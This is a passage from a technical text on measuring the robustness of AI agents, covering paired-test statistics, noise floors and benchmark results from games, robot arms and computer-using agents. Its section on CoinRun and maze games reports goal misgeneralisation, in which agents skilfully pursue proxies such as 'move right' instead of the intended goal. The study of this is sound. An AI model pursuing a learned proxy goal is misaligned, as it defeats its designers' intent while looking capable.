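and chance alone takes it beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. In the example, z is 0 and the p-value is 1. If 50 cases had broken and 30 had healed, z would be −20 / √80, or −2.24, with a p-value of about 0.025. That would be fair evidence that the altered version is harder.

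When there are few flips, the choice among versions of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children examined before and after a transplant. Seven acquired a breathing problem and one lost it. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, the traditional "exact" version gives 0.070, and the "mid-p" version, a less strict form of the exact test, gives 0.039. After checking 9,595 scenarios, Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences, and recommend either of the other two.

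No version of McNemar's test can show that behaviour stayed the same, because the test only detects whether behaviour flips more often in one direction than the other. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a real case like the invented example when comparing language models with compressed copies that are cheaper to run. On one set of 198 exam questions, 17.17 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17 per cent from wrong to right, so the p-value was 1 even though about a third of the answers had changed.

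That was the most extreme case, from an older and noisier group of models. But across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the median flip rate was 12 per cent, while the median difference in accuracy was only 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had earlier introduced "flips" as a measure for compressed models, and GUI-Perturbed reports flip rates for computer-using agents (discussed in a later section).

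Testers can also define a flip more broadly. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, counts a flip whenever the model's chosen option changes, even from one wrong option to another. This is useful for safety. If an agent fails by stopping in one version and by deleting a file in the other, a count based on success alone would not record the change.

### How large a change "no change" can hide

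The net change in the example was exactly zero, but another 400 cases might have given a different answer. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by luck, is

√(b + h − (h − b)² / n) / n

This gives √80 / 400, or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval from −4.4 to +4.4. The data are therefore compatible with a real drop of 4 points.

A tester who wants to claim that success did not change should run an equivalence test instead. In Singh's procedure, the tester sets a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and then checks that the 90 per cent interval lies inside it. Here that interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7, so the tester could claim equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin beforehand.

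The number of pairs such a test needs depends largely on the flip rate. If the true difference is zero, the test needs about 8.6 × flip rate / margin² pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. With a flip rate of 20 per cent, that is about 690 pairs for a margin of 5 points and 4,300 for a margin of 2.

Detecting a drop of the same size takes slightly fewer pairs. For single paired runs, the general formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) comes to roughly 7.8 × flip rate / drop². An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point drop would take about 630 pairs. Halving the drop to be detected quadruples the number.

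An equivalence test covers only the average. An agent that passes with a flip rate of 20 per cent may still have become unreliable on some cases its owner depends on, so the flip rate should be reported with the test result.

### When no run fails

When serious failures are rare, the tester often sees none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all finish without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. With 300 runs and no failures, the bound is 0.99 per cent, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

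This "rule of three" comes from medicine, where the failures are side effects of drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points to the more flexible exact formula. At 99 per cent confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so the tester needs about 460 runs without a failure to get it below 1 per cent. If one run fails, the 95 per cent bound becomes about 4.7/n, and getting it below 1 per cent takes roughly 475 runs.

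A bound of 1 per cent may be too loose. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day could fail nearly ten times a day and still satisfy it.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to an automatic checker for an agent's violations. If the checker catches only half of them, 300 runs without an alarm support an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the violation rate, instead of the 1 per cent that a perfect checker would support.

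### A thousand runs, ten textures

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes, 100 on each of ten table textures, and sees no failures. The formula gives a bound of 0.3 per cent, which is reasonable for more runs on the same ten textures in the same proportions. For any one of them, the bound is 3 per cent, because it rests on 100 runs. (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way.)

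For textures in general, the evidence is much weaker. An agent that always fails on one texture in 20 and never on the others would fail in 5 per cent of runs on fresh textures. But ten textures drawn at random would all be harmless with probability 0.95¹⁰, so about 60 per cent of such tests would produce 1,000 clean runs. If each texture counts as a single observation, the upper bound on the share of textures on which the agent fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent.

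The same problem affects intervals around an average. Runs that share a texture form a cluster, and their results tend to go up or down together. A clustered standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations from the overall mean)² )

If the runs within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. The clustered standard error is larger if the runs tend to deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up before they are squared.

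If the agent's 1,000 runs are split evenly across ten textures, and it succeeds in 95 per cent of runs on nine of them and 45 per cent on the tenth, its average success rate is 90 per cent. The ordinary standard error is 0.95 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 88 to 92 per cent. The clustered standard error is 4.7 points, five times as large, and gives an interval of 81 to 99 per cent. For estimating average success across textures, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 40 independent ones. Even the wider interval is too narrow with so few clusters. The usual small-sample correction pushes its upper end above 100 per cent, which is a sign that ten textures are too few for this kind of calculation.

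Real benchmarks show effects of similar size. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two sets of probes and treated each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the independent unit. McNemar's test, which compares paired results, will also overstate the evidence if 400 pairs consist of 40 cases with ten alterations each, unless the tester resamples or groups by case.

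When new textures are easy to generate, the simplest choice is to draw a new one for every case. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of the average over n items with T repeats each as σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² the variance between repeats of one item. For a fixed total of nT runs, using more items with fewer repeats always reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running ten items 40 times each.

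Repeats become worthwhile when the tester has no more cases to add. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from repeated answers to one question from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Pairing two models' results by question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. The remaining noise often comes mostly from repeated answers, which averaging over repeats reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that Wang could typically detect between two models was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging over more repeats cannot remove the noise from the choice of questions.

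### Agents that vary from call to call

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same agent can succeed and then fail on an identical case. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

This makes the table of 400 pairs ambiguous. A steady agent could have produced it if the change broke 40 cases and healed 40 others. So could an erratic agent that always succeeds on 240 of the cases and succeeds half the time on the other 160, whatever the version. In a single pair of runs, those 160 cases would split on average into 40 double successes, 40 double failures, 40 breaks and 40 heals. Adding the 240 certain double successes gives an expected table identical to the one above, even though the change had no effect.

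The tester can tell the two agents apart by running the default version twice. The steady agent gives the same outcome both times, while the erratic one flips in about 20 per cent of cases. This flip rate when nothing has changed is the noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures it by rerunning the uncompressed model, and Kaplan's "null test" similarly compares two samples from one model.

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can give a misleading estimate of the effect. Let u be the chance of success on a case in the default version and v the chance in the altered version. The flip rate is then u + v − 2uv, and the noise floor, the chance that two default runs disagree, is 2u(1 − u). If u is 0.5 and v is 0, both are 50 per cent and the difference is zero, even though the agent always fails in the altered version.

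Measuring the noise in both versions fixes this. Two runs of the altered version disagree with probability 2v(1 − v), which is that version's noise floor. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors from the flip probability leaves (u − v)², which is zero only if the change makes no difference to that case. The average over the 400 cases is 20 per cent for the steady agent and zero for the erratic one. Two runs per version are enough to estimate this average, though more runs help to identify which cases changed.

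The share of spread across versions, which statisticians call an intraclass correlation, is a similar comparison. It equals V_across / (V_across + V_within), where V_across is the variance between the versions' underlying success rates on a case and V_within is the variance between repeats of that case in one version. The share is 1 for the steady agent, because every difference between runs of the same case comes from the version, and 0 for the erratic agent, because none of the differences do.

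Mustahsan and colleagues group runs by task instead, so a high value in their results indicates consistency, whereas a high value when runs are grouped by version means that the version affects behaviour. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4o with search scored 0.304, so about 70 per cent of the variance came from trial-to-trial randomness.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the measure to different configurations of an agent. It subtracts each task's average before pooling, because differences between tasks would otherwise look like differences between configurations. It also warns that rare but severe failures inflate the within-version part out of proportion to their frequency. This is a problem for safety tests, where those failures may matter most. OpenApps, a test of computer-using agents described in a later section, also reports spread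 across versions.

The order of the calls matters too. If all the default runs happen on Monday and all the altered ones on Tuesday, any change to the model in between will look like an effect of the alteration. Companies do update a hosted model without changing its name. Interleaving the default and altered calls, by alternating or shuffling them, avoids most of this problem because any drift then affects both versions about equally.

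A placebo edit tests whether the agent reacts to any change in its input, however trivial. The tester adds a third version that changes only formatting, such as the number of blank lines in a document. In an invented example, the agent breaks a rule in 5 per cent of default runs, 8 per cent of placebo runs and 9 per cent of altered runs. The altered rate is 4 percentage points above the default rate but only 1 point above the placebo rate. The placebo increase is itself a finding, because blank lines should not make an agent break rules.

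*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) combines repeated, interleaved calls with a formatting placebo. Its results support the general point that the way a benchmark presents a case can change the score.

Some testers try to avoid the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature, because the change alters the model's behaviour and can make the results noisier. The model may start to always get a question right if it used to do so 60 per cent of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40 per cent of the time. In Miller's example, where success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions. A simpler objection is that the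 result of a robustness test should apply to the agent at the settings its users will have.

The scorer can also cause false differences. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. A new page layout or date format could cause similar errors in an automatic scorer. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, but in a randomisation test the judge may also see the altered details, which could change its biases. The tester can hide those details from the judge where possible and check by hand a sample of cases where the verdict changed.

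## Results from games and robots

If an agent fails after a change to its environment, its earlier success depended on something that changed. A well-chosen change can also reveal which rule the agent was following, because two rules that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour after the change. The clearest examples come from video games, where researchers can easily train many agents and move one object at a time.

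### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level.

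The agent kept its skill at jumping and dodging but used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In a 2021 version of the work, they called it an "objective robustness failure". The current name, goal misgeneralisation, comes from Shah and colleagues, who published further examples in 2022.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's path through the test levels. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward, and the path's probability is averaged over many candidate rewards. In the second, the agent is following a policy with no goal, and the probability is averaged over many such policies. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation than under the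 second. For CoinRun, the team proposed the rule "move right", and further experiments favoured it over the similar rule "move to the wall".

Moving the coin is a sensitivity test, because the agent now needs different movements to succeed. An ordinary invariance test would probably have missed the problem. Procgen generates a new layout for every level, so the agent had trained on varied levels and coped well with new ones. But in all of those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place, so only a change that separated the two could show which rule the agent had learned.

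Randomising the coin's position also helps in training. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

Results from a maze game were less encouraging. The team first trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The games differ too much to compare strictly, but the results suggest that how widely the position varies matters more than how often it varies. "Go right" is the wrong rule whenever a coin is in the middle of a level, even if this happens only a few times,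 but "go to the corner" remains almost correct if the cheese moves by only one or two squares.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if the proxy never matched the goal exactly. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce item. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

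### What an agent collects by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. An agent that runs from left to right will sometimes hit a coin in its path, so this figure alone does not show that the agent was usually pursuing the coin.

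For comparison, the team used an untrained script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The script had no information about where the coin was, but it got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With so many levels, the difference is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to seek the coin. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava survives longer, gets further and so passes more coins. The team also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

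The script is a useful baseline, but it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in its indifference to the coin. Langosco and colleagues isolated the coin's influence better by calculating how often the agent would have hit the coin if it had been invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it. Armstrong and colleagues note that the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ.

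The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong's team works at the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes its proprietary method for inferring the intended goal. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, about a fifth more than the standard agent. It beat the script by 16.20 points, whereas the standard agent beat it by 3.63, and the paper describes this as a more than fourfold improvement. Both descriptions are correct. However, the new agent had trained further on levels with random coins, though without their rewards, and a person had told it which of two candidate goals was right, so its score, unlike the standard agent's, is not a zero-shot result.

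### Colour, shape and the training seed

Langosco and colleagues also built a test in which the agent could not use position as a clue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. The training did not establish which of the two mattered, so either choice is a mistake only if the designer intended the other.

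Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 trained agents and over ten million episodes. They found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow could therefore have been a preference for the object the agent could see. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends, which also cut the time to train one agent from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

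Their measure of preference has a baseline like the one for CoinRun, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by chance. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, agents stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted an 80 per cent rate as a full preference. They measured skill separately, by episode length. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, while a random one took 96.

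The researchers then trained 100 agents with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

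The way computers store colour explains this result. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the green grid alone. That agent can also detect a yellow gem or a green line, but it can barely detect a red line, so it picks the gem over the red line and seems to prefer colour to shape. An agent that happened to learn from the red grid will choose differently.

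Colour preference accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it. Across the 100 agents trained on plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

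Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents occur once in 512 training runs, a tester who trains three agents has a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing one. A robustness result therefore applies only to the network tested. If the developer retrains the agent, even with identical code and data, the tester has to run the test again. To support a claim about a training method, the tester has to test agents trained with many different random seeds.

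### Atari games with the difficulty turned down

An agent that has learned the right rule can still fail at a new version of a game if that version is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing games in ways that should make them no harder. Their software, HackAtari, edits the memory of a running Atari game to recolour objects, freeze enemies or stop traffic. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The score should stay the same or rise, which makes this a directional test like those in CheckList.

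The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The team ran 30 episodes of each version, ten for each of three random seeds, and reported the average of the middle half of the scores. The table gives results for three games and three training methods (DQN, PPO and IMPALA). The score in Boxing is punches landed minus punches received, in Breakout it is points for destroying blocks, and in Pong it is the agent's points minus its opponent's, with 21 as a perfect win.

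| Game | Version | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Original | 92 | 99 | 94 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Breakout | Original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout | All blocks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Pong | Original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 | −15 | 6 |

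Thirty episodes are enough to establish drops of this size, but not smaller differences such as IMPALA's three-point drop in Pong, where the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap.

Pong gives the best evidence about which rule an agent has learned. The computer-controlled opponent normally moves up or down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's position and play well without watching the ball. In the altered version, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. The ball moves as before, so an agent that tracked it would play just as well. DQN and PPO went from winning almost every point to losing most of them, which is consistent with a rule based on the opponent. Such a rule is a shortcut, because the opponent's position was useful in training only as a guide to where the ball was.

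The recolouring results are harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues treat drops across their variations as signs that the agents had learned misaligned policies. But an agent that scores −1 in Boxing doesn't look like it is skilfully pursuing another goal. It may have lost track of its own boxer, which would be a capability failure in the CoinRun study's terms. The PPO agents also received their images in greyscale, so turning a player red changed only its brightness for them. Part of the drop could come from poor contrast with the background. A tester could check this by asking people to play from the same small greyscale images.

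Scores can also mislead when a simplification removes a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a joey. Removing the monkeys and the coconuts they throw makes the game safer but also removes the points for punching, so some drop in score would be reasonable. However, the missing points don't fully explain PPO's fall from 13,525 to zero, because the fruit and the joey were still there and a typical run collected neither.

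To confirm that the variations were easier, the team recruited about 130 people online, none chosen for gaming skill. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and one variation of it for 15 minutes each. On the variations, scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

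The comparison supports the claim that most of these variations are not harder for people. It is less fair as a contest between people and machines. Every person played the variation last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice, while the agents could not learn during the test. The agents also started from scores that few beginners reach, so their scores had more room to drop. Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA still scored above the human experts used as a reference. The paper's title claims more than this evidence can support, although the agents' scores did collapse.

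### Seven kinds of change for a robot arm

LIBERO-Plus applies the same idea to vision-language-action models. Fei and colleagues (October 2025) started from the 40 tasks of LIBERO, on which several models score above 95 per cent, and generated 14,000 candidate variants across seven factors. They dropped the variants that all or most of the models had solved, then balanced the rest, which left 10,030. The scores allow comparisons between models and between factors, but because of this selection they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in ordinary use.

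The team tested ten versions of openly available models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The first column gives results for the unaltered LIBERO tasks, and the factors follow from highest to lowest average score.

| Model | Unaltered | Background | Light | Wording | Layout | Noise | Starting pose | Camera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 15.6 |
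| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 93.6 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 10.4 | 55.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 97.6 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 55.6 | 67.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 21.6 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
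| NORA | 87.9 | 58.6 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 12.8 | 37.0 | 2.2 | 39.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 17.1 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 27.9 | 0.1 | 25.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 42.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 31.2 | 55.2 | 68.4 |

In the first round of tests, before the filtering, changing the camera cut success by about 62 percentage points on average across the ten models, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it by about 60, compared with 23 for changing the background. The effect varied widely between models. When the background changed, WorldVLA lost 65 points, while OpenVLA-OFT lost fewer than five. Four of the ten models belong to the OpenVLA-OFT family (RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training by reinforcement learning), so the averages reflect fewer than ten independent models.

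A new wall or tabletop leaves every object at the same place in the picture, and the movements that worked before still work. A new camera angle shifts everything in the picture but leaves the right movements unchanged, while a new starting pose changes the movements needed. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a fixed link between places in the picture and arm movements.

The paper's abstract calls the changes that lower the success rate below 30 per cent "modest". That word fits a small shift in the arm's joints better than the strongest camera changes, which swing the view by up to 75 degrees.

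### What the models relied on

Several follow-up experiments tested this interpretation. The layout factor combines adding unfamiliar objects to the scene with moving the target object, so Fei and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Adding objects made little difference to five of the models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, but moving the target significantly reduced their performance. The combined layout score does not show this difference. Those five models could ignore clutter but relied on the target being roughly where it had been in training, much as the CoinRun agent relied on the coin's position.

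The test with blacked-out cameras, described earlier, showed how much some models can do with the wrist camera alone. That camera sits close to the objects, and changes in lighting affect its picture less. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera is largely responsible for robustness to light. The team also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without that camera, which allows a more direct comparison. In the first round, the normal version lost 11 points under changed lighting, and the version without a wrist camera lost 27. The wrist camera clearly helps, but the original OpenVLA, which also lacks one, lost 72 points, so something else must account for most of its weakness.

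Rewording the instruction lowered the models' scores by only 25 points on average, which looked like a strength. The team had a language model rewrite the instructions in three ways: adding chatty but irrelevant context, replacing names with descriptions, and changing the reasoning steps needed. Some rewrites test more than wording. In one example, a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food" and the front of the stove becomes an area for adjusting heat, so a person might have to guess what the robot should do.

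As an earlier section described, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction on one group of tasks, which involved putting a named grocery item into a basket. On the longer tasks, a blank instruction reduced its success considerably. Recordings of the runs with a replaced goal showed that the arm worked well but picked up the wrong item. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task, and when told to pick up the tomato sauce, it picked up the butter.

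The scores for separate groups of tasks show the same pattern. Rewording the instructions did little harm on the grocery tasks, where the scene reveals the task, but much more in LIBERO's "Goal" group, where the same scene serves for several goals and the robot needs the instruction to know which one applies. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0 per cent of the grocery tasks and 53.2 per cent of the Goal tasks. RIPT-VLA completed 80.8 and 45.4 per cent.

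Part of the apparent robustness to rewording therefore came from ignoring the instructions, a form of the excessive invariance that a later section discusses. The abstract states that models tend to ignore instructions "completely", which is too strong even for OpenVLA-OFT, because its performance dropped on the longer tasks and the Goal tasks. The claim also doesn't hold for all newer models. In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, π0.5 usually reached for whichever object the instruction named.

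### Two changes at once

The measure that Fei and colleagues use for combined changes starts from successful runs. Imagine running the robot equally often with neither change, with only the first, with only the second, and with both, and then looking only at the successes. Let S be the sum of the four success rates, s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁. The share of successes that had both changes is s₁₁ / S, the share that had the first change is (s₁₀ + s₁₁) / S, and the share that had the second is (s₀₁ + s₁₁) / S. The measure is the first share minus the product of the other two, which simplifies to

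gap = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / S²

It is zero when s₁₁ equals the multiplicative prediction given earlier, s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀, and negative when the robot does worse than predicted.

Readers can check the result using the published success rates. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of runs in unaltered scenes, 57.3 per cent with a moved camera, 71.5 per cent with image noise and 36.7 per cent with both. The multiplicative prediction for both is 57.3 × 71.5 / 97.1, or 42.2 per cent, which is 5.5 points above the actual rate. The same calculation gives a shortfall for all 15 pairs of factors, and would still do so if the unaltered rate were 100 per cent. The largest shortfall, 12.9 points, was for a changed background with a moved camera, so a background change that seems almost harmless alone can matter considerably when the camera has also moved.

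"No interaction" can also mean that the losses add up, instead of following the multiplicative rule. The model loses 39.8 points from the camera and 25.6 from the noise, so both together should leave 97.1 − 39.8 − 25.6 = 31.7 per cent. The actual figure, 36.7 per cent, is better than that. Of the 15 pairs, 7 do worse than the additive prediction and 8 do better.

Neither rule is correct in general. Adding is right if the two changes break entirely separate cases. That can't be true of every pair here, because it would give a success rate of −0.7 per cent for a moved camera with a new starting pose. The paper concludes from its gaps that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". The data support the narrower claim that single-factor results don't reliably predict performance under two changes. A tester who cares about a particular combination should run it and report the success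 rate itself.

The statistical support also varies between pairs. In the paper's tests, 12 of the 15 gaps have a p-value below 0.05, but only five would remain significant after a strict Bonferroni correction for testing 15 pairs.

### Scores a year later

Training on varied scenes raises the scores, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues used their generator to produce more than 20,000 successful runs and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. The model's total score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Its camera score rose from 55.6 to 92.8, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees, so the gain shows robustness to angles close to those in training. The extra runs did not vary the starting pose, and the score for that held-out factor rose only from 21.7 to 30.3.

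Other teams improved their results without training on the variations. *DIVA* (October 2026) reduces the influence of parts of the picture that seem irrelevant to the instruction, which raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6 to 72.6 per cent. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) trains a model to predict future video as well as actions, with extra weight on the parts of the future that the robot's actions affect. It reports a total success rate of 87.8 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent without the extra weight.

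| Model | Background | Light | Wording | Layout | Noise | Starting pose | Camera | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 88.9 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 82.2 |
| ΔWAM | 94.1 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 58.4 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 60.9 | 87.8 |

The ΔWAM paper describes its total of 87.8 per cent as all successes divided by all variants tested, but weighting its seven factor scores by the number of variants in LIBERO-Plus gives 82.8 per cent, which would put ΔWAM below π0.5. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6 per cent, almost exactly its reported total. The ΔWAM team may have tested a different mix of variants, but the factor scores are a safer basis for comparison than the total.

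Scores for the same model can also differ between evaluations. *ΔWAM* lists π0 twice, at 53.6 per cent and, from a rerun, at 69.4 per cent. In the rerun, its camera score rose from 13.8 to 61.0. These gaps are much larger than the lead of one new method over another, so small differences between published results mean little.

By late 2026, starting pose was no longer the hardest factor for every model, and ΔWAM had nearly solved it. Camera changes remained difficult for all three models in the table, though *Recompose and Refine* reported 88.4 per cent on them for its new model. Layout was ΔWAM's weakest factor, at 58.4 per cent, and neither of the other two models in the table reached 90 per cent on it.

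The difficulty of a factor also depends on the benchmark. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots, ΔWAM completed 91.3 per cent of the layout variants but only 19.1 per cent of the camera variants. Fast-WAM, the model whose design it builds on, completed 30.4 per cent of the camera variants.

Small tests on physical robots also suggest that background changes may be harder to handle than simulation results indicate. The ΔWAM team trained a separate policy for each task and scored the robot's progress from 0 to 1. When they replaced the tabletop background in a board-wiping task, π0.5 fell from 0.57 to 0.10 and ΔWAM from 0.80 to 0.20, although both had scored about 94 per cent on background changes in simulation. Each figure averages only three trials, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain. Still, a high simulated score for background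 changes is weak evidence that a robot trained on a few real demonstrations will cope with a new table.

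## Results from computer-using and tool-using agents

A computer-using agent operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A tool-using agent sends structured requests to other programs, such as a call to a function that cancels a booking. In most current agents of both kinds, a language model chooses the actions.

Domain randomisation carries over easily to computer-using agents, because software already draws web pages from hidden data. In the earlier notation, s is that data (for example, the events in a calendar), f is the theme or the font, and the observation o is the resulting screenshot. For a tool-using agent, o is text consisting of the user's request, the names and descriptions of the available tools, and the tools' outputs.

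Many computer-using agents receive both a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. A new colour scheme changes the screenshot but not the outline, so an agent that reads both can rely on the outline when only the page's appearance changes.

### Eight versions of six apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small apps: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Editable text files set each app's data and appearance, and one copy needs less than 10 MB of memory, so a tester can run thousands of versions with few computing resources. The paper includes fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A run succeeds only if the apps' data end up exactly as they should. The agent can take any route, but it fails if it adds the milk and also deletes another item.

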